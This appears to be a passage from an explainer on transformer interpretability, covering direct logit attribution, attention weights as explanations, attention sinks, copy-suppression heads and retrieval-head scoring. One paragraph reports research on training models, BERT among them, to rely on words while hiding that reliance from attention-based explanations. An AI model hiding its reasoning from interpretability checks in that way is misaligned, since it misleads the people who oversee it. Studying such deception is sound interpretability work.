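The toy head from the previous section wrote (0.38, −0.02, 1.6), and its DLA for "Mary" minus "John" was 0.2. A head that wrote a vector ten times as long in the same direction would have a DLA of 2.0 at the same S. If RMSNorm acts on each output separately, it divides the first head's output by about 0.95 and the second's by about 9.5, so both heads get a score of 0.42. These scores keep the same sign as the DLA, but their sizes can't be compared between heads.

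In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue number sequences. They applied the final normalisation to each head's output and compared the result with the correct next item. Heads in the first layer scored positive, those in the second near zero, and those in the third negative. They don't say whether they reused the full stream's scale when normalising. If they didn't, the signs of the scores are still informative, but their relative sizes are not.

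*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) argues against reading a head's output alone and instead takes the difference between the stream's reading with the head and without it. Multiplying each head's output by the unembedding, with no normalisation, picked out mainly heads in the first layer, whereas the difference picked out mainly heads in the last two layers. The second result is from before the paper divided the difference by the original reading.

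### Models that normalise again after attention

Chinchilla normalises the stream before it enters each attention block, each MLP and the unembedding. Some other models, including Google's Gemma 2, also normalise the attention block's output before adding it to the stream. In those models, a head's contribution to the stream is no longer its raw output, because the extra layer divides by a scale calculated from all the heads in the block together and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which can also change the vector's direction. DLA has to include both steps to score the vector that the model adds to the stream.

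Even with that correction, each head's contribution depends on the other heads in its block. Suppose a block has two heads whose outputs are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4, so their sum has length 5. If the extra normalisation shrinks the sum to length 1 and the gains are all equal, the heads add vectors of length 0.6 and 0.8 to the stream. Without the second head, the first head's contribution grows from 0.6 to 1, although its calculation hasn't changed. Freezing this scale as well keeps the terms additive but adds an approximation like the one for S.

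### Reading early layers through the final unembedding

A head in an early layer writes to the same stream that the unembedding reads, so its DLA is a valid term in the sum. But training may have shaped the head's output mainly for later components to use. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three things that such a direct score leaves out, from least to most serious for early heads: the final rescaling, later heads that amplify or cancel the head's output, and MLPs that transform it.

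The paper treats the final rescaling as roughly the same for all heads at a given position, so that omitting it doesn't change their ranking. That holds if S is kept fixed. If S is recomputed after each removal, two heads with the same DLA of 0.5 can have exact effects of 0.50 and 0.31, depending on how much each one lengthens the stream. The other two omissions, later heads and MLPs, are errors only when estimating the total effect, since the direct effect excludes them by definition.

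*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) proposes a partial remedy. The tuned lens keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer. These transform the residual stream so that the usual normalisation and unembedding give a prediction close to the model's final one. If later layers regularly turn one direction in the stream into another, training can build that conversion into the matrix.

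However, the translation is linear, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* notes that no linear method can capture what MLPs do to a write, because MLPs are non-linear. Even later heads act linearly on a write only while their attention patterns stay the same. The lens is also trained on the whole stream, not on single heads. Its constant vector belongs to no head in particular, and its matrix reflects what a direction tends to predict across the training text, whether or not later layers use that direction in the current sentence.

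The lens's score for a single head is therefore not a direct effect. In the toy example, position A wrote mostly into a third dimension that favours neither "Mary" nor "John". If later layers usually turned that dimension into support for "Mary", a tuned lens could give position A a positive score, even though position A's direct effect on the choice between the names would still be zero.

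## How much does a head's attention pattern say about its contribution?

A position's contribution to a head's direct effect is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of the vector the head would write if it attended only to that position. The attention pattern shows only the weight. Because weights are easy to plot over a text, many researchers took a large weight on a word to mean that the word was responsible for the output. Several groups tested that assumption from 2019 onwards, mostly on models simpler than today's transformers.

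### The case against weights as explanations

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied models built on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention step takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into an answer. For each word, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weight with the output's sensitivity to a small change in that word, holding the attention weights fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

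The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handled each word separately.

They also changed the weights of trained models while keeping everything else the same. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but an alternative set that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The clearest exception was medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights there did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

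Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items instead. They trained models to classify questions by topic and reviews by rating, then set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, say the study found that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", but the results of this test are much milder.

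The weights did worse as a full ranking. Serrano and Smith removed items from the highest weight downwards until the predicted class changed, which often meant removing a large share of the text. They repeated this with a ranking based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. For 10 of the 16 models whose encoders combined information from several words, the gradient ranking changed the prediction with fewer removals on more than half the test texts. In models without such an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

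### The reply, and models trained to hide their attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce the replacements. The average film review in their data has 179 words and the classifier outputs one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same answer.

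Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one such model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its weights differed substantially. The weights could still vary a lot, though less freely than the per-text search had suggested.

They next tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processed each word without its context, and fixed the weight it gave each word in advance. These are its F1 scores:

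| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly carry information about which words predict the answer. They are weaker evidence of how the LSTM itself used those words, because another LSTM made nearly the same predictions with weights that were mostly poor guides for the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on two news datasets. They excluded both datasets from further tests, since you can't test whether attention explains a model's predictions if the model doesn't need attention.

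Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention, by adding a penalty to the training objective for any attention on those words. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a dataset where gender was a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and was right 96.4% of the time. With the penalty, it put less than 0.01% of its attention on them and was right 96.7% of the time. A model that never saw the gender words was right only 93.3% of the time, so the penalised model must still have used them.

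Models can use information from pronouns while giving them very little attention, and they did so in two ways on a task that depended entirely on pronouns. When researchers set the remaining attention to the pronouns to zero, a BiLSTM still got over 99% of cases right because it had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A model without an encoder dropped to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their tiny attention weights.

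### Do these results apply to transformer heads?

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all tested classifiers in which only an output layer follows the last attention step. Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT, a 2018 Google transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. They penalised the largest attention weight that any head placed on the pronouns from the position used for classification, and blocked attention from the other words to the pronouns. That weight fell from 99.7% to below 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%. A BERT model without access to the pronouns reached 72.8% accuracy. So a transformer can be trained to use a word without this showing in these weights, although ordinary training includes no penalty that would encourage it.

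The classifier results also have a close connection to direct effects. In a classifier with a linear output layer, attention affects the answer only through a weighted sum, which has the same form as a head's direct effect. If a head's weights change from a_j to a′_j and nothing else changes, its direct effect changes by

```
change = Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) × (o_j · u) / S
```

where, as before, o_j is the vector the head would write from position j, u is the direction that separates the two answers, and S is the final scale. If o_j · u is the same for every position, the change is zero whatever the new weights are. This is one way in which shuffled weights can leave a classifier's output almost unchanged.

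*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this account. It trained modified LSTMs to give different positions more distinct vectors, and shuffling the attention weights in these models did change the output significantly.

In a head that copies names, by contrast, changing the attention weights can reverse the direct effect. Suppose the head would add 2 to the "Mary" minus "John" logit difference if it attended only to "Mary", and −2 if it attended only to "John". With weights of 0.7 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", and the rest on positions that favour neither, its direct effect is 1.2. Swapping the two weights makes it −1.2. So although the classifier studies show that weights can be irrelevant, we can't use their numbers to estimate how often this happens in transformer heads. A transformer also has many later components that can respond to a changed pattern, whereas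 these classifiers have none.

### Weighting by the length of the write

A large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of a_j × o_j, the vector that position j adds to the head's output, instead of the weight a_j alone (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020).

They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads often attend strongly to [SEP], a special token that marks the end of a passage, even though changing the attention weights on it hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from [SEP] were short where the weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], so the two largely cancelled, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

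Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT's heads therefore seem to limit the influence of common words mainly by producing shorter vectors for them, which an attention map wouldn't show.

Length still isn't enough to find the direct effect, because the effect also depends on direction. In the earlier toy example, position A had 80% of the attention and an even larger share of the total length, but the head's whole direct effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John" came from position B. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel in the head's output. A head can also write a vector that lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

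### Different patterns with the same output

In long texts, different attention patterns can give exactly the same head output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed why in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. The vectors a head would write from different positions all lie in a small space, with at most 64 dimensions in BERT. If a text has more positions than the space has dimensions, some of these vectors are linear combinations of others. Attention weight can then usually move between positions without changing the head's output.

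For example, suppose a head can write (1, 0) from one position, (0, 1) from a second, and (0.5, 0.5), the average of those two, from a third.

```
weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6:   0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)
weights 0.5, 0.5, 0:     0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1)                     = (0.5, 0.5)
```

Everything after the head receives the same vector in both cases, so the head's direct and indirect effects are the same. The two patterns differ only in how they divide the head's contribution among positions. If u is (1, −1) and S is 1, the first pattern gives contributions of 0.2, −0.2 and 0, while the second gives 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

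Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the pattern that doesn't affect the head's output. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and correlated less with them as texts grew longer. It also lacked the raw weights' peak at [SEP] in the middle layers, which is consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found. But effective attention can be negative, so we can't read it as the share of attention each position receives.

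Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to freely altered attention weights also applies here. The head's query and key weights produced one pattern and might never produce the alternatives. The pattern is still good evidence about how the head selects positions, even when we couldn't infer it from the head's output alone.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text matches the head's query. Many heads then put it on a token from which they write very little, called an attention sink. In BERT, the sink is often [SEP]. In models that generate text from left to right, it is usually the first token, which every later position can read.

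Suppose a head would write a vector of length 0.1 from the first token and one of length 2 from "Mary" before attention weighting. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the two positions add vectors of length 0.09 and 0.2. If the head's query matches "Mary" better and the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, the lengths are 0.03 and 1.4. The weight on the first token mainly controls how much the head writes from the other tokens. A weight of 0.9 there suggests that the head is nearly inactive, not that the first token matters to the prediction.

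Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks also help the model as a whole. Each head that reads from other positions mixes their information into the current one. Over many layers, too much mixing can make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds little to the current position, which helps keep the vectors distinct.

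Gated attention gives a head another way to contribute very little. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by learned values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. Attention sinks largely disappeared in models trained this way. This result fits the view that ordinary heads use sinks to reduce their output. It also means attention patterns in models with and without gates aren't directly comparable. In a gated model, a head can attend strongly to "Mary" while its gate removes most of its output.

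### A position holds more than its own token

Attention maps label each position with the token that entered the model there, but only the first layer reads that token's embedding alone. Heads in later layers read a vector that also contains information earlier layers added from other positions. Brunner and colleagues found that this mixing was strong in BERT. A token's share in the vector at its own position fell with every layer, though it usually remained the largest single contributor, and much of the rest came from nearby words.

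The same process probably explains several of the classifier results. Attention weights agreed much better with other measures of importance when the encoder processed each word separately. The BiLSTM that Pruthi and colleagues tested could work without attending to the pronouns because the neighbouring positions already held the information.

In a left-to-right model, a position can hold information only from its own token and earlier ones. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the position of "Mary" can't hold information about either "John", but the position of the second "John" can hold the information that this name has already occurred. A late head that attends to that position could therefore read "this name is a repeat" instead of the name itself. The attention pattern would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes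 what the position holds while keeping the attention weights fixed.

### Forcing heads to attend

A researcher can also set an attention pattern and measure the result. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) did this in four open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They chose a head and a pair of positions, such as an ambiguous pronoun and the earlier noun it refers to, and set the head's weight between the two to 0.99. The weights on all other positions shrank in proportion, and everything after the head was recomputed, so the method measures a total effect.

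Most of their tests concerned translations that depend on earlier sentences. They counted how often the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than versions with one wrong word. Testing every head on every pair of positions would have been too slow, so they used gradients to pick promising combinations and forced the attention only in those.

They also applied the method to the indirect object task in EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model. The model chose the right name 99.9% of the time, which left almost no room for higher accuracy, so they measured the logit difference between the two names instead. The difference was 5.26 without intervention. The largest gain, over 57% or about 3 logits, came from a single head in layer 20.

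This gain came from forcing the head to attend to the first mention of the wrong name. In the example sentence, that means attending from the final "to" to the first "John", which makes "Mary" more likely relative to "John". The head's output may directly lower the score of the name it attends to, or later components may use that output to lower it. Someone looking only at the attended token would have predicted the wrong effect. The result also doesn't show how much the head normally contributes, because the head may rarely attend to that position.

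When Maka and colleagues forced a head's attention weight at a given position to 0.99, the logit difference generally didn't increase if the weight was already high. They found the same in translation and suggest that several heads do the same job. But a small gain doesn't by itself show that a head is unimportant, because a weight that is already high has little room to rise.

Suppose two heads would each add 1.0 to the logit difference if they gave all their attention to "Mary", and that attention to other positions adds nothing. Suppose also that later components don't respond to the heads' outputs.

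| | Normal weight on "Mary" | Normal contribution | Contribution at 0.99 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Head Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Head X contributes 18 times as much as head Y in the ordinary run, but forcing head Y's attention gives a gain about ten times as large as forcing head X's. Forcing attention finds heads that could contribute more if they attended elsewhere. To test whether a head's existing attention matters, a researcher has to lower the attention weight.

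Maka and colleagues did lower the attention weight for two heads in the translation tests, trying values down to 0.01. Accuracy didn't fall significantly, which is better evidence that the model could translate as well without that attention. But accuracy changes only when a different translation becomes the most probable, so either head could add to the correct word's logit in every sentence without affecting accuracy. Other heads could also make up for the loss when the weight is lowered.

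## How can a head attend to a token and promote a different one, or suppress it?

A head's OV circuit works roughly like a table. Each row stands for a token the head might read, and the entries in that row are the amounts by which reading the token would raise or lower the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The attention pattern only sets the weight of each row. The architecture doesn't require the largest entry in the row for "Paris" to be the one for "Paris".

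For example, suppose three heads each put 0.6 of their attention on "Paris" and write nothing from any other position.

| Invented head | Entry for "Paris" | Entry for "France" | Direct effect on "Paris" | Direct effect on "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +3 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Suppresses | −3 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Converts | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1.8 |

All three heads have the same attention map. For heads in later layers, the table is only an approximation because the vectors they read also contain information from other positions.

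### Heads that copy the names they read

The three name movers in GPT-2 small (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) behave like the copying head. Wang and colleagues found that, on sentences about Mary and John, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Using 500 samples, the researchers also compared each head's attention to a name with the dot product of the head's output and that name's unembedding direction, and found a correlation above 0.81. These dot products leave out the final normalisation, but attempts to include it gave similar correlations.

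Part of this correlation follows from the arithmetic, because a position's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of the vector read there. If that effect were the same for every name, attention and contribution would be correlated whether the head promoted names or suppressed them. The positive sign suggests copying, since a head that suppressed names could show an equally strong negative correlation.

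Wang and colleagues therefore tested the OV circuit separately, using what they call a copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. This gives the vector the head would write if it attended only to that name.
3. Use the unembedding and the final normalisation to turn this vector into scores for all tokens.
4. Check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

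The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the five tokens the head's output promotes most. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The score uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure how strongly a head promotes the name. It also uses vectors from early in the network, whereas the name movers read them after eight or nine more layers have added information.

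### Two heads that write against the names they read

Path patching also identified heads 10.7 and 11.10, but their effects had the opposite sign. Replacing either head's output raised "Mary" relative to "John", so the original output must have favoured "John".

Like the name movers, these two heads attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and tested their OV circuits by reversing the sign of the OV matrix and recalculating the copy score. The score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. So when one of these heads attends to a name, that name is almost always among the tokens it suppresses most.

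Wang and colleagues speculated that heads opposing the right answer help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more specific explanation for head 10.7 by studying it on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They argue that its main role is to lower the score of a token that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. For the prompt "All's fair in love and", this works as follows:

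1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love". Its query reflects the current prediction, and this matches the key at that position.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested the second step on the head's QK circuit. They used each token's unembedding direction as the query, to imitate a residual stream that predicts that token, and compared it with keys made from every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when they made the query from the token's own representation after the first MLP, which suggests that the head responds to predictions. This comparison matters because GPT-2 uses the same matrix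 for its embedding and unembedding, so the first result could also have come from matching identical tokens.

For the third step, they calculated how the OV circuit would change every logit if the head attended to only one token. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was itself among the ten most suppressed. In ordinary text, when head 10.7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

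This also explains the head's behaviour on the names task. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Because "Mary" is the right answer, this makes the prediction worse, though not enough to change the model's top prediction. On ordinary text, however, suppressing copied tokens lowers the prediction loss on average.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) can miss this benefit if a researcher scores only the correct token. Suppose the correct token, "war", has a probability of 20% and "love" has 50%, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1 and changes no other logit. "Love" falls to about 27%, and "war" rises to about 29%. The head's DLA for "war" is zero on raw logits and almost zero on centred logits, because lowering one logit hardly changes an average over 50,000. DLA on the difference between the "war" and "love" logits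 would show the full effect of 1.

### How much of head 10.7 does this explain?

McDougall and colleagues estimated this by deleting everything in the head's direct effect except copy suppression. They split the head's output into one vector per source position. For the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, they kept only the part of each vector that lowered that token's logit. They replaced the vectors from all other positions with averages.

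They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For comparison, they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average.

```
share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept)
                      / (divergence with the whole direct effect replaced)
                = 76.9%
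```

In the 1% of cases where replacing the whole direct effect changed the predictions most, the share was 88.1%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads gave 95.2%.

The 76.9% is based on KL divergence, so it is not the share of the head's output that is copy suppression. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If the deletion had shrunk all the head's logit changes by the same factor, keeping 52% of each would have been enough to score 76.9%, because 1 − 0.48² is about 0.77. The figure also covers only the head's direct effect, although McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the prediction loss was direct.

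McDougall and colleagues also checked actual completions, sampling from the 5% where head 10.7 had the greatest effect. That 5% accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a completion as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and one of the ten it suppressed most. Of the sampled completions, 80% qualified. They don't claim to predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or by how much.

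It's less clear why training produces such heads. Head 10.7 makes the model's predictions less certain, while most heads make them more certain. This is consistent with hedging, though McDougall and colleagues note that it could be a side effect of suppressing copies. They also considered whether the heads correct for GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix, which would favour repeating the current token. But Pythia models don't share this matrix and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

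### The same two heads on false statements

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied what GPT-2 small does when a prompt contradicts a fact it otherwise completes correctly. They used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In about 96% of them, the model ranked the word from the prompt ("Google") above the true answer ("Apple").

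They measured how much each head's output favoured "Google" over "Apple". The three name movers and head 10.10 were among the heads that strongly favoured "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 strongly favoured "Apple", and accounted for 33% and 37% of all negative contributions in the network. Yet both groups attended mainly to "Google".

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured "Apple" by suppressing the false answer rather than by promoting "Apple". Their average contributions to the false answer's logit were −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads, and their contributions to the true answer's logit were also below the average for their layers. Lowering the false answer's logit increases the difference between the two logits as much as raising the true answer's logit by the same amount. Someone who saw only the difference might conclude that these heads recall facts, when they mainly suppress a copied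 word.

Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose to about 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from about 30% to 50%. More attention to the false answer therefore made the model give the true one more often. These experiments measured total effects. The second also used unrealistic attention weights, because they were multiplied after the softmax without rescaling the others, so a weight of 0.5 would become 2.5. For that reason, the result confirms the direction of the heads' influence but not its normal size.

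On both tasks, the heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to copy. This hurts performance on the names task, where the copied name is correct, but helps on the fact task if the goal is the true answer. Taken literally, though, the word "Redefine" arguably makes "Google" the correct answer on the fact task.

### Suppressing tokens that haven't appeared

A head can also lower the scores of tokens other than the one it reads. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each of its 729 main tokens represents placing one digit in one cell, for example a 5 in row 1, column 4. The model solved 97.5% of the test puzzles.

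Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to the digits already placed in certain rows, columns or boxes. Once a column contains a 5, the rules forbid another 5 in that column. A useful head must therefore attend to the token that placed the 5 and lower the logits of different tokens, those that would place a 5 in the column's other cells.

Kniazev and Fijalkow used DLA to examine heads that attend to particular rows, columns or boxes. If a digit was already present in one of these, the head lowered that digit's logit in every cell of that row, column or box. If the digit was absent, the head raised the digit's logit in those cells, even though there was no such digit to attend to.

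A head can produce this pattern if each digit it attends to lowers its own logit and slightly raises all the others. Suppose attending to a 5 subtracts 6 from the logit of 5 and adds 1 to the logit of every other digit, and that the other digits work the same way. If the head divides its attention equally between a 5, a 6 and a 7, each of those digits gets (−6 + 1 + 1) / 3 = −1.33, and each absent digit gets +1.

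Kniazev and Fijalkow then replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages. Each replacement raised the logits of illegal placements in the head's own part of the grid by an average of 0.94 to 1.69. In comparable parts of the grid that the head didn't specialise in, those logits fell by 0.11 to 0.22. These are total effects, but they agree in direction with the DLA results. The heads' roles are unusually clear, perhaps because the model is small and does only one task with fixed rules. Heads in a language model may have less clearly separated roles.

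### Finding heads that answer without copying

Many questions about a long text have answers that a model can't find by matching words. For example, a story might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character lives in Paris. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote "Yuki".

Wu and colleagues published a method in 2025 for finding retrieval heads, which bring information from the text into the answer. A head gets credit if the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and is also the token the model produces. This works when the answer is copied directly, but a head that attends to "Tower" and promotes "Yuki" gets no credit. The top head's score fell from 0.97 on copying questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a set of questions that require understanding the passage.

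*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* scores a head by what it writes instead of by the token match. As before, a_j is the head's attention to position j, and o_j is the vector it would write if it attended only there. The unembedding direction of the correct answer token is w_y. The relevant passage has n tokens, and the whole text has N.

```
contribution of position j:    φ_j = a_j × (o_j · w_y)

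score for one answer token:    (sum of φ_j over the passage)
                               − n / (N − n) × (sum of φ_j over the rest of the text)
```

The first line is the per-position form of DLA without the final scale. The second line compares the passage with an average stretch of the same length from the rest of the text, which removes contributions that are the same at every position, such as a general preference for common words. A head's final score is the average over all correct answer tokens in the questions that the model answered well enough.

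The paper illustrates the difference with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A puts 0.30 of its attention there but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Head B puts only 0.08 there and contributes 1.3. Head A would rank higher by attention, and head B would rank higher by Logit-Contribution Scoring.

For head B to promote "Yuki" when it attends to "Eiffel Tower", the vector at that position must already contain information about Yuki that earlier layers put there. Head B's OV weights are the same for every text, so they can't contain a rule that turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki", a connection that exists only in this story. They could contain a rule that turns "Paris" into "France", which would work in any text. A head that promotes a different word from the one it attends to may therefore be copying information that arrived at that position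 earlier.

The score also differs from the head's total direct effect. In another illustrative calculation, the relevant passage makes up 12 of 3,000 tokens and contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The rest of the text contributes 58.3, which the formula scales down to 0.23 and subtracts, so the head scores 4.47. More than 90% of the direct effect comes from outside the passage, but the head scores high because the passage contributes much more per token.

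### Does the score find heads that matter?

The paper tested the score on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1 families. It ablated the top-ranked heads and evaluated the models' answers to 800 new questions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ablation replaced each selected head's query with a fixed average vector. This left the OV circuit unchanged, but the head could no longer use the question to select positions. The experiment tested whether these heads' attention mattered, and the measured effect included the responses of later layers.

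| 50 heads ablated in Qwen3-8B, chosen by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| The same formula with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Token matching on copying questions | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the result between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of the number of heads. Ablating 50 heads selected by Logit-Contribution Scoring also brought the result close to zero in four of the other five models, and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B. The models still answered simple arithmetic problems and questions about well-known facts with near-normal accuracy, so the ablation hadn't simply broken them.

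The attention-only control makes the same comparison between the passage and the rest of the text, but replaces φ_j with a_j. In Qwen3-8B, it accounts for about half the gap between the best token-matching result and Logit-Contribution Scoring, and including what the heads write accounts for the other half. Including what the heads write also helped in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, but made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, it made the ranking worse. With 20 heads ablated, ROUGE-L was 0.118 for the attention-only ranking and 0.369 for Logit-Contribution Scoring.

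The result could be circular. If the score selects heads that write towards the answer, ablating them might lower the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. As another control, the paper therefore ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which it treats as supporting the answer mainly from outside the relevant passage, and performance stayed near normal.

That control is weaker than it seems. A head also gets a negative score if it reads the passage and suppresses the answer, as head 10.7 might, and there is no reason to expect ablating such a head to harm performance. The type of ablation also matters, because a fixed query may change a head's output very little if the head already reads broadly from the rest of the text.

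The selected heads aren't specific to answers that require interpretation, since ablating them also harmed direct copying in five of the six models, though by less. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B also reduced accuracy on two other tests of long texts. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. On MuSiQue, however, ablating the heads chosen by token matching did more harm than ablating the selected heads in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B.

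### Where the direct score and causal tests disagree

Logit-Contribution Scoring measures only a head's direct effect, so it misses whatever later heads and MLPs do with the head's output. The paper tested whether this explains the reversal in Gemma-3-27B by scoring heads through a tuned lens instead. The tuned lens closed much of the gap with the attention-only ranking when many heads were ablated, but made the ranking worse when few were. The missed indirect effects therefore don't fully explain the reversal.

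The paper also compared the score with causal patching in two models. It ran each model on a text with the relevant passage removed or scrambled, and inserted one head's activation from a run on the intact text. It then measured how much this raised the correct answer relative to the strongest alternative. This captures the head's total effect in the altered run.

The two methods mostly picked heads from the later layers, but only 2 of their top 10 heads matched in Qwen3-8B, and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B. Causal patching tests one head at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only as a group. The paper concludes that its top-ranked heads matter collectively and doesn't claim that each one is important alone.

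Some of the disagreement in Gemma-3-12B came from heads in the first layer, which Logit-Contribution Scoring ranked highly but causal patching didn't. The paper suggests that later layers may cancel these heads' direct contributions, or that other heads may compensate when only one head is changed. First-layer heads read only the embeddings of individual tokens, so they can't use the meaning of a whole question to find the right passage. So a high direct score for one of these heads isn't good evidence that it retrieves answers this way.

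## How can a head with little direct effect matter to the prediction?

Some heads have little direct effect on any token's logit, yet the prediction gets much worse without them. This can happen when a head's output changes where later heads attend or what they write.

### How one head changes another

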